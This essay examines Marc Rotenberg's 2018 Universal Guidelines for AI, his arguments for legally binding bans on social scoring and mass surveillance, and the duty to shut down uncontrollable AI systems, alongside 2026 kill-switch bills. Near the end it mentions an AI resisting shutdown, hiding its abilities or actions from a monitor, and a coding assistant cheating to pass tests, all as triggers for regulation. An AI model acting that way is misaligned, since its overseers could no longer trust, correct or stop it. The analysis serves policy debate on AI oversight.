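# Marc Rotenberg's case for binding AI red lines and a duty to shut down uncontrolled systems

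## Marc Rotenberg and the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI

Marc Rotenberg is an American privacy lawyer who campaigns for legal limits on artificial intelligence. He wants the law to forbid some uses of AI, whatever safeguards a company or government offers. People who work on AI policy call such bans "red lines". He also wants the law to require whoever runs an AI system to shut it down if people can no longer control it. Both demands go back to the Universal Guidelines for AI, a list of twelve principles that civil-society groups published in Brussels in October 2018, with Rotenberg as a leading author.

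### From privacy law to AI policy

Rotenberg came to AI through his work on privacy. After law school he worked for Senator Patrick Leahy as counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in 1994 he co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaigning group in Washington. Georgetown Law, where he teaches, credits him with more than 60 appearances before Congress and more than 100 amicus briefs, which are written arguments that outsiders to a case submit to the court. He has also co-written several casebooks on privacy law.

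EPIC worked mostly through existing law, by filing complaints with regulators, suing and requesting government records. One complaint led to a 2011 consent order between Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, according to Privacy Conference 2018's speaker biography, *Marc Rotenberg*. A consent order is a settlement that the company must obey or face fines.

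EPIC's work on algorithms began in 2014 with a campaign for people's right to know how software had reached a decision about them. After the White House held a closed meeting on AI policy in May 2018, EPIC petitioned for public comment. Several scientific societies and nearly 100 experts joined the petition, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), a submission to the US National Science Foundation. The Universal Guidelines followed within months.

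Rotenberg left EPIC in 2020 and founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that he runs as executive director. The first of its stated goals is to promote the Universal Guidelines. CAIDP advises governments and international organisations, trains people in AI policy and publishes a weekly bulletin. Its board includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI.

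CAIDP's main publication is a yearly index that grades national AI policies. The first edition rated 30 countries in 2021, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). The 2026 edition rates 90 countries on twelve metrics and sorts them into five tiers. In his lecture slides *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, Rotenberg (2026) put six countries in the top tier, including Canada and the United Kingdom, and the United States in the third. In *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, Whitford (2026) suggested that lawmaking by individual states may account for even that third-tier place.

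The index tracks what governments have signed and published more closely than what they forbid. Several of its metrics measure whether a country has endorsed a particular framework, such as the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. Rotenberg helped draft those principles, according to his American Law Institute member profile, *Marc Rotenberg*. A high grade does not mean that a country has AI law a court could enforce. Canada is in the top tier even though its AI bill failed in parliament.

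### Brussels, October 2018

The guidelines came out under the name of the Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC set up in 1996 to give the public a say in decisions about the internet (Think Digital Partners, 2018). Accounts of who wrote them differ a little. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) credits the proposal to Rotenberg alone. TU Wien's more recent biography, *Marc Rotenberg*, says he "helped draft" them. According to CAIDP's own history, computer scientists, human rights experts, campaigners and scientific societies issued them together. Rotenberg can safely be called a leading author, but not the sole author.

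The Public Voice circulated a draft for comment on 9 October, two weeks before the launch. The final text added a duty to evaluate a system before deploying it. It also extended primary responsibility to institutions that fund AI, where the draft had named only those that develop and deploy it. It dropped a requirement that decisions be replicable and a ban on using data beyond the purpose for which it was collected. That ban is standard in data protection law, so on this point the guidelines were weaker than the tradition they came from.

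The launch took place on 23 October at the Palais d'Egmont in Brussels, during the annual conference of the world's data protection and privacy commissioners. Rotenberg chaired a panel on how legal obligations might supplement ethical ones. The programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), lists the British and Irish data protection commissioners and the chair of the European Data Protection Board among the panellists. The guidelines' first audience was therefore largely regulators who already enforced privacy law, and it included few people who built AI systems. Giovanni Buttarelli, who as European Data Protection Supervisor oversaw privacy in the EU's own institutions, endorsed the text that day.

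On launch day, more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries supported the guidelines, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018). EPIC reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations two days later, and over 250 experts and 60 organisations from more than 40 countries by 31 May 2019. CAIDP reopened the list for the fifth anniversary, and its *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) reports 41 countries represented as of 17 November 2023.

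The signatories included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Academics and technologists also signed, including Shoshana Zuboff, Bruce Schneier and Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed racial and gender bias in face recognition. The totals are approximate, because CAIDP's published list of 2018 endorsers repeats a few names. It also includes an organisation in Fiji whose name is a random string of letters and digits, which suggests that nobody checked every entry. The established bodies on the list are therefore better evidence of support than the number of signatories.

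### The twelve principles

The final text, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), fits on a page and contains two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions.

| Type | Guideline | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Transparency | People may know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them |
| Right | Human determination | People may have a person make the final decision |
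| Obligation | Identification | The public must know which institution is responsible for a system |
| Obligation | Fairness | Systems must not reflect unfair bias or discriminate impermissibly |
| Obligation | Assessment and accountability | Institutions must weigh purpose, benefits and risks before deployment, and answer for the system's decisions |
| Obligation | Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions must ensure all three in the decisions a system makes |
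| Obligation | Data quality | Institutions must know where their data came from and whether it is sound and relevant |
| Obligation | Public safety | Institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and install safety controls |
| Obligation | Cybersecurity | Institutions must secure systems against attack |
| Obligation | Termination | Institutions must shut down a system that people can no longer control |
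| Prohibition | Secret profiling | No institution may run a secret profiling system |
| Prohibition | Unitary scoring | No national government may give its people a general-purpose score |

Most of the guidelines read as absolute, but the drafters qualified some of them in an explanatory memorandum that The Public Voice issued with the text. They conceded that nobody can insert a human decision before each action of a self-driving car. In such cases, the right to human determination means that a person must assess the outcome after the system fails. They also conceded that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, though an explanation must still be possible. However, they made the assessment obligation stricter than it looks by writing that a project "should not move forward" if an evaluation reveals substantial risks, which makes the obligation a conditional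 ban.

As the drafters acknowledged, the split between rights for individuals and duties for institutions comes from data protection law, specifically the "fair information practices" that date from the 1970s. These rules give people the right to see and correct records about themselves, and give record keepers duties of accuracy, security and openness. The memorandum traces the transparency principle to the US Privacy Act of 1974, to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981. The main reference document was the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009, an earlier Public Voice text, according to CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a call for signatures issued by the body that represents civil society at the OECD.

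This inheritance works well when a system decides a particular person's loan application, job application or prison sentence, because someone has a right, someone else has a duty, and there is a decision to contest. It works less well when a system does damage without deciding anything about anyone, as when an attacker hijacks it or its operators lose control. The public safety, cybersecurity and termination obligations address these cases, and they rely less on the idea of an individual contesting a decision.

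The drafters chose the word "institutions" over the more familiar "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent and ongoing. The term covers public and private bodies that develop or deploy AI systems. The one exception is the prohibition on unitary scoring, which applies only to national governments. The drafters thought competition and regulation might limit scoring by private bodies, but saw no such check on scoring by governments.

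The memorandum limits the guidelines to systems that affect people's rights. It does not define AI beyond assuming some degree of automated decision-making, and it expressly includes rule-based software. The guidelines would therefore cover a fairly simple program that rejects claims for welfare benefits, but presumably not a chess program. Coverage does not depend on how capable a system is or how much computing power went into it.

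### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

The drafters wanted governments to adopt the guidelines "in national law and international agreements", and they also wanted them included in ethical standards and the design of systems. The reference to law matters because much of what is called AI governance has no legal force.

A binding rule is one that a court or regulator can enforce. The European Union's AI Act contains several. The first, which prohibit certain uses of AI, took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the policy timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A company that breaks those prohibitions faces a fine even if it never agreed to them. A voluntary commitment is a limit that a company or government sets for itself and can change without legal penalty. For example, a developer that pledges to follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI can later withdraw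 the pledge without breaking any law.

The distinction between the two is not always clear, as EPIC's complaint about Facebook had shown. The FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep their information private and had then repeatedly allowed others to see it. A regulator can sometimes hold a company to a promise while the promise stands. But Facebook had been free to promise less, and the FTC still had to enforce the order that followed. In March 2018, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Rotenberg published "How the FTC Could Have Prevented the Facebook Mess" (listed in CAIDP's *Commentaries*). The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion the next year for violating the order.

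In his 2026 slides, Rotenberg contrasted the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is legally binding, with "soft law" such as the OECD principles. However, the convention binds only the states that ratify it, and his figure of 45 countries includes both those that have ratified it and those that have only signed it.

The Universal Guidelines are a civil-society text with no legal force, so organisations that endorsed them in 2018 took on no enforceable duty. The digital-rights group Access Now helped to organise the Brussels event, and its *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* later described an explosion in 2018 of "toothless" ethics guidelines and other voluntary schemes. The Universal Guidelines were no more binding than the rest, but their sponsors set them apart by treating them as a draft for legislators and regulators and seeking out some who would adopt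 it.

On 26 October 2018, three days after the launch, EPIC asked the National Science Foundation to adopt the guidelines and enforce them across the research it funds. This would not have required a new statute, since a funder can attach conditions to its grants. In November EPIC urged US senators to write the guidelines into American law, and Rotenberg went to Paris to ask the OECD's member countries to endorse them, as EPIC reported. By April 2019 he was calling for red lines, in a letter to the *New York Times* that urged the United States to draw them with other democracies.

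Governments accepted some of the twelve principles more readily than others. In August 2019 EPIC welcomed a Council of Europe draft recommendation on AI and human rights because it contained nearly all the principles. EPIC asked the drafters to add the bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring, and the duty to terminate a system that humans can no longer control. CAIDP was still asking governments for prohibitions and a termination obligation in the policy recommendations of its 2025 index.

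## Why Rotenberg wants social scoring and mass surveillance banned by law

Rotenberg makes his general case for bans in two short pieces. In *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024), he and Christabel Randolph, CAIDP's associate director, urged American lawmakers to prohibit unsafe AI systems. Rotenberg (2026) made the case more fully in a January essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. He wants to forbid social scoring and mass surveillance, among other uses. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them better or worse as a result. Mass surveillance means watching or identifying whole populations rather than named suspects, for example by face recognition in public places.

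### The argument for bans

Rotenberg starts from the claim that some harms are "systemic and irreversible once entrenched". A bank can correct a mistake about one person's loan, but a city-wide network of face-recognition cameras is much harder to undo once the police depend on it and residents have learned to be careful about what they do.

He then argues that explanations of automated decisions are useful but do little for people who cannot challenge those decisions. He therefore wants people to be able to question and correct the decisions of most AI systems, and to obtain redress. He thinks bans are needed most where an institution has far more power than the people it affects and they have no realistic way to resist. Someone whose face is scanned by a camera in a railway station, for example, may never learn of it and so never have the chance to contest it.

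Rotenberg does not expect companies and governments to restrain themselves. He writes that experience in data and consumer protection shows the need for enforceable rules, and for institutions able to apply them, rather than voluntary commitments. He cites no cases in the essay, though EPIC's long fight with Facebook is an obvious one. He also thinks clear bans help developers know what is prohibited and leave companies less room to shop around for the loosest rules. The second benefit depends on countries adopting similar bans, since a ban in only one country gives companies a reason to go elsewhere.

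"Irreversible" is too strong. In the Netherlands, automated risk profiling of childcare benefit claimants contributed to disproportionate enforcement against them. A court later found SyRI, a government system for flagging likely fraud, unlawful. The Dutch state could stop using the system, though it could not repair all of the damage.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a ban doesn't follow from transparency being insufficient. Audits, supervision and court appeals are also options, and Rotenberg recommends them for other kinds of AI. So his case for a ban depends mostly on his claim that the people affected cannot resist. This seems right for face recognition in public places, but less so for scoring. A benefit claimant who receives a letter cutting off her payments at least knows that something has happened and may be able to appeal.

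A strength of his argument is that it holds even if the technology works well. A face-recognition system that never made a mistake would be even more effective for mass surveillance. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, found that campaigners often justify bans by pointing to errors, but that some warn against relying on this argument because accuracy improves.

### Lawn darts, powdered gloves and the power to refuse

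Randolph and Rotenberg remind American readers that their government already bans some products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden throwing game, in 1988 after a few deaths. The Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves because of an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". These examples show that regulators can ban a product without being hostile to technology, and that they need not wait for a large number of victims.

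They are less help in deciding what to do about social scoring. A lawn dart is a single object that causes visible injuries, and a hospital that gives up powdered gloves can buy gloves without powder. Scoring is one use of software that has many others, and people disagree about when it becomes unfair. The glove ban was also the work of an agency applying a broad standard to evidence about one product. It is a good precedent for giving a regulator the power to ban AI systems, but a weaker one for writing a fixed list of bans into a statute. The article's comparison with cars points away from bans altogether, because governments allow cars on the road subject to safety rules. (Randolph and Rotenberg are also wrong that every US state inspects cars annually. Many do not.)

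Randolph and Rotenberg make a better point about impact assessments, the risk studies that many AI laws require. They argue that an assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in "no go". The drafters of the 2018 guidelines took the same view. Randolph and Rotenberg add that this outcome is routine for environmental assessments. But an assessment can stop a project only if someone has a duty to act on it, which makes American federal law a poor example. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's effects, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it does not require them to choose the least harmful option.

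### How his list changed

The 2018 guidelines prohibited two practices, and EPIC already knew one of them, secret profiling, from litigation. EPIC (2019) told Massachusetts legislators that it had successfully sued US Customs and Border Protection for documents about secret tools that assigned "risk assessments" to travellers.

The drafters narrowed the other prohibition, on scoring by national governments, before publication. An early draft from EPIC would have barred a national government from keeping any score on its citizens or residents. Read literally, that would have outlawed a tax office's risk ratings. The final text forbids only a "general-purpose" score, which The Public Voice explained in its memorandum carries "a predetermined outcome across multiple domains of human activity". If one office gave a person a low score, every other office would then judge that person the same way.

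The 2024 article still describes social scoring as a government practice. By January 2026, Rotenberg's examples of what to ban included scoring "by governments or private actors", mass biometric surveillance in public spaces, and fully automated decisions in areas that need human judgement and due process. The 2018 prohibitions did not include mass surveillance. The item on automated decisions turns an individual's earlier right to a human decision into a limit on what institutions may do. The 2026 examples omit secret profiling, but nothing suggests that he now accepts it.

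Including private actors reverses the drafters' 2018 decision to leave private scores to competition and regulation. Rotenberg does not explain the change in the essay. One possible reason is the EU's AI Act, whose ban covers companies as well as governments. There is also a good argument for the change, since competition between landlords does not help a tenant if every landlord buys the same score.

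### A welfare-fraud score that decides who gets a flat

A hypothetical case shows the difference between the texts. Suppose a city's welfare office uses AI to estimate from several years of benefit records how likely each claimant is to commit fraud. The housing office then uses the scores to rank applicants for social housing, and people with high scores move down the list.

The 2018 ban on scoring applies only to national governments, so it does not cover the city. It is also unclear whether a score with two uses is "general-purpose". The ban on secret profiling applies if the city hides the system, but the city could avoid it by publishing what it does. The city would still have trouble meeting other guidelines, including the duties to ensure that data are relevant and to abandon a project that carries substantial risks.

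Under the AI Act, the city would probably be breaking the law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sets out the test in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Someone must supply or use an AI system that evaluates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour. The housing office cannot defend itself by saying that another office produced the score, or that an official makes the final decision, if the score plays a significant enough part in that decision.

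The city's best defence is that benefits and social housing are related, because both are public support for people in need. But it would still have to show that a suspicion of fraud justifies a longer wait for a home. The original fraud score might well be lawful, provided the welfare office used relevant data and treated people proportionately. It would be much harder to defend if it used social media activity or a spouse's nationality, both of which appear in the European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring.

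If the ban did not apply, the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems might not either. They allow these systems subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight, but respondents to a Commission consultation complained that the list of high-risk systems does not expressly mention social housing. If the city used a simple points formula, the AI Act might not apply at all, whereas the 2018 guidelines expressly cover rule-based software.

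### What three international texts forbid

Rotenberg often cites three international texts in support of red lines. They differ a great deal in what they require.

| Text | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Nobody; states decide how to apply it | None stated for these uses | No penalties |
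| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024, amended 2026) | Listed practices, including unfair social scoring and live biometric identification by police in public | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Police may use live identification against specific threats such as terrorism; military uses fall outside the Act | National authorities, the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
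| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No named use; parties must consider whether bans are needed | States that ratify it, and the EU | Parties may exempt national security; defence falls outside it | Each party's own law; no fines under the treaty |

Randolph and Rotenberg write that the UNESCO text "explicitly prohibited" mass surveillance and social scoring. Its wording does prohibit them, but the description is misleading because a government can ignore the recommendation without breaking any law. UNESCO's then head, Audrey Azoulay, said that it left states "the responsibility to apply it at their level", BioEdge reported. Newspapers also called it a ban, but the loose wording matters more coming from Rotenberg because his whole argument depends on the difference between an enforceable rule and a statement of principle. He and Randolph describe the Council of Europe convention more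 carefully, as urging countries to consider bans.

The convention was not yet in force in mid-2026. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* shows no other ratification up to the end of June. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so for companies in the EU the treaty adds little to the Act's Article 5.

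Article 5 is the only one of the three with penalties, and legislators extended it in 2026. That May, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that the Act did not prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. An amending regulation then banned such systems. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), and Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the bans have applied since 2 December.

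Cooper, Hansen and colleagues (2026) explain in *EU AI Act Update* that the new bans do not apply to the supplier of a general image generator if it has taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent such pictures. For these suppliers, the ban works more like a safety standard than a red line in Rotenberg's sense. The same package of amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

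Enforcement has barely begun. Authorities started enforcing the prohibitions only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after they took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As of June, only nine of the 27 member states had appointed both kinds of authority the Act requires, and six had appointed neither, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. FPF found no announced action over social scoring. The Act's first enforcement test came in October and concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December, there was no sign of a fine under Article 5. Rotenberg warned in his essay that rules without credible enforcement may be only symbolic, and it is too early to say whether that will be true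 of Article 5.

### Too rigid or too weak

Critics can reasonably complain that bans are less clear than Rotenberg suggests. The housing example depends on the meaning of words such as "unrelated" and "disproportionate". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, accepts in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 calls for "a case-by-case assessment", and the Commission's guidelines on how to read the article are not binding. During the 2026 negotiations, Finland objected that adding new prohibited practices reduces predictability (Council of the EU, 2026). If developers cannot tell whether a ban covers them, they may drop useful products or ignore the ban.

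Lists of banned practices also become outdated. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, left out sexual deepfakes, and only new legislation could add them. A flat ban can also prohibit things that few people want to stop. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The chatbot is lawful only because the Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm.

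The best evidence for flexible standards comes from the Netherlands, where the data protection authority did not need a ban on social scoring to find the tax administration's register of suspected fraud unlawful. The register had no legal basis and no properly defined purpose. General principles like these requirements can cover systems that no legislator foresaw. Rotenberg could reply that they worked only after officials had used the register on people, and that a ban might have deterred them from building it.

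Rights groups make the opposite complaint, that the bans have too many exemptions. ARTICLE 19 warns that exemptions "can swallow any rule". Several American cities banned official use of face recognition from 2019 onwards, but some exempted criminal investigations, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and some later reversed their bans. In Europe, the digital-rights network EDRi complained that the limit on police use in the first draft of the AI Act had so many caveats that "it can scarcely be called a prohibition" (EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* (2021)). The European Parliament voted in 2023 for broad limits on biometric surveillance, but negotiators then weakened them.

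Both complaints are largely correct, but they are hard to address together, because each exception that allows a useful application also makes a ban harder to predict and easier to evade. Rotenberg does not say in either piece which exceptions he would accept. For mass surveillance this is probably the most important question, because the police are the most likely users and also the most likely to receive an exemption. A ban with almost no exceptions seems workable for live face recognition in public, which is fairly easy to define. There is no sharp line between social scoring and ordinary credit checks or fraud detection, so any workable ban on scoring will need conditions like those in the AI Act.

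### Anthropic's limits as a test

Neither complaint shows that companies' own limits would work better. Two events in 2026 involving Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, are relevant to this question.

In February Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it considers a model too dangerous to release. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan's reason is close to an argument for Rotenberg's position, because a law would also bind competitors within its reach, though a defender of flexible standards could call the change sensible adaptation. Gantt adds that seven leading companies promised the White House in 2023 to test powerful models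 before release, and that most had retreated from the promise by 2025.

The other event is less simple because this time Anthropic kept its promise. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply chain risk. The department then ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

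A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, when the September ruling still stood, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

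The dispute shows that a company will sometimes hold to a limit even when doing so hurts it considerably. But the limit achieves little on its own, because the Pentagon can buy from a supplier that has none. Gantt agrees with Anthropic's two prohibitions but thinks elected representatives should set them, and he worries that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. People who doubt that Congress will act can fairly reply that a weak limit is better than none.

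Rotenberg's list would not have settled the matter either. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) warns that AI can draw inferences about people from large government holdings, including data bought from commercial sellers, even if the government obtained every dataset legally. The mass surveillance that Rotenberg names in his 2026 essay is biometric and takes place in public spaces, so a ban in those words would not cover such analysis. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention also exclude military uses. To replace Anthropic's contract terms, a law would have to cover data analysis as well as cameras, and apply to the armed forces.

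## The duty to shut down an AI system that humans cannot control

Rotenberg's proposed bans would stop certain systems before anyone uses them. His other main demand concerns permitted systems that later go out of control. The last of the Universal Guidelines gives an institution "that has established an AI system" an "affirmative obligation to terminate the system". The obligation applies "if human control of the system is no longer possible".

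### Who must act, when and how

The duty falls on the institution that "established" the system. This is easy to apply to a bank that runs its own software, but harder to apply to a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool built by one company and hosted by another. The hospital probably established the system, because it put the tool to use, but perhaps only the two companies can turn it off.

"Affirmative" means that the institution must act without waiting for a complaint or an order. Loss of control triggers the duty, so an institution would have to shut down an uncontrollable system even if it had not yet harmed anyone. The duty would not apply to a face-recognition network that did exactly what the police wanted, which is one reason Rotenberg needs bans as well.

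The institution must then "terminate" the system. The guideline includes no milder step, such as slowing the system down or cutting off some of its users. It is unclear whether the institution must delete the system or only stop it running. Stopping it seems enough, and investigators would want the system intact.

### A duty that may come too late

The draft of 9 October 2018 had a different trigger, requiring an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The Michael Dukakis Institute posted this wording while the guidelines were open for signature, so some early supporters may have had the draft in mind.

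The draft wording depends on predicting a loss of control, so an institution would have to act while it still had control. That is the right time to act, but few institutions will ever know that they are about to lose control. The final wording depends on something that people can at least try to observe. Read literally, however, it imposes the duty only when nobody can perform it, because switching a system off is itself a form of control. An institution that can still terminate the system retains some control, so its duty has arguably not begun.

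The duty is best understood by distinguishing between directing a system and stopping it. A driver whose steering fails may still have brakes. On this reading, the duty begins when people can no longer direct or correct a system, and they can fulfill it as long as they can still stop the system. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) supports this reading. It calls the obligation "the ultimate statement of accountability" and adds that it "presumes that systems must remain within human control". An institution that takes this presumption seriously has to build a way to stop a system before losing control of it.

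However, the guidelines do not expressly require an off switch. The closest requirement is to install safety controls on systems that operate physical devices. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal signed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state, credits the guidelines with a "termination principle" but restates it as a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate. This ban avoids the problem of timing.

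Rotenberg came closer to an advance duty in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, 2021), an article he wrote with Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist who worked with him on the guidelines. They wrote that it is not enough to have a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who takes part in the system's decisions. Institutions that deploy AI must also "maintain control of these systems". An institution could breach that requirement by letting its control weaken, well before it failed to respond to an emergency.

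The same article extends the termination obligation to "everything from power grid controllers to semi-autonomous weapons systems". These are sensible examples because losing control of either could kill people, but abruptly terminating them is also dangerous. An operator that shuts down a grid controller without a replacement may cause the blackout it was trying to prevent. The guideline makes no exception for this and does not require a backup.

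Rotenberg has developed the termination obligation much less than his case for bans. In a 2021 reply to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, published in *Maintaining Control Over AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, he endorsed Shneiderman's argument that people must always keep control of the technologies they create. He proposed impact assessments before deployment and public reporting, with the reporting modeled on the annual reports that Congress has long required on electronic surveillance by the police. Neither the reply nor his January 2026 essay mentions termination.

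### What the guideline leaves open

The guideline does not define control. Control must mean something looser than prior approval of each action, because the drafters allow for self-driving cars. If a single ignored instruction counted as a loss of control, companies would have to shut down almost every chatbot now in use, but the duty would almost never apply if only total and permanent disobedience counted.

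The guideline also does not specify who decides that humans have lost control of a system. The institution presumably decides first, since it must act without an order. That is hard to reconcile with Rotenberg's view that companies do not restrain themselves, because a company that declares its own system uncontrollable loses revenue and invites lawsuits. A law based on the guideline would need a regulator or court that could overrule the company.

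The duty is harder to apply to copies. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. Each organisation that installs such a model has arguably "established" its own system and owes the duty for its own copy. Nobody is then responsible for all the copies together, and the developer could not recall them. The same is true if someone steals the weights.

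Finally, the guideline sets no penalty, as one would expect of a text without legal force. Legislators who wanted to adopt it would have to write most of the operative law themselves.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill is much more specific than the guideline.

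| | Termination obligation (2018) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any institution that has established an AI system | Companies that sell access to a system built with over $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Trigger | Human control is no longer possible | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Who decides | Not specified | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
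| Required action | Terminate the system | Whatever proportionate step the Secretary orders, up to full shutdown |
| Reporting | None | Within 15 days of learning of an incident |
| Penalty | None | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down entirely. This is the bill's most useful addition to Rotenberg's idea, because it requires companies to have these controls in place before anyone needs them.

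The bill's covered incidents include unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism. The broadest is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover a coding assistant that cheats to make a customer's software pass its tests. The requirement that orders be proportionate would presumably prevent a shutdown over something so minor, but the definition leaves much to the Secretary's judgment.

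The most important difference between the bill and Rotenberg's duty is who decides to shut a system down. Rotenberg makes the operator responsible for that decision, while Lieu and Moran give it to a government department. Under their bill, a company would have to be able to shut its system down, report incidents and obey orders, but it would not have to shut the system down on its own initiative. In his January essay, Rotenberg wrote that enforcement authorities need the legal power "to intervene before harms become widespread". That is compatible with a power to order shutdowns, but he wrote it six months before the bill appeared, so it is not an endorsement of the bill.

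Other governments and legislators have not gone as far. On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required a shutdown button for superintelligent models. Rand Paul objected, which was enough to defeat the request, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before anyone understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

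Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His executive order calls for recommendations but does not require a switch. He chose four experts to advise on the recommendations, including Alondra Nelson, one of the two White House science advisers whom Kisselburgh and Rotenberg addressed in their 2021 article. When he named them, a mandatory switch was still a proposal under consideration, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). In mid-November, Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still described the American measures as proposals in their explainer *AI Kill Switches*.

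The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, and had shown no sign of changing its mind by early December. Hale's title refers to the objection that a British switch would not stop systems built in the United States. The same objection applies to Rotenberg's duty if only one country adopts it, and helps to explain why the guidelines call for international agreements as well as national laws.

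### Hackers, forged orders and the Fable 5 suspension

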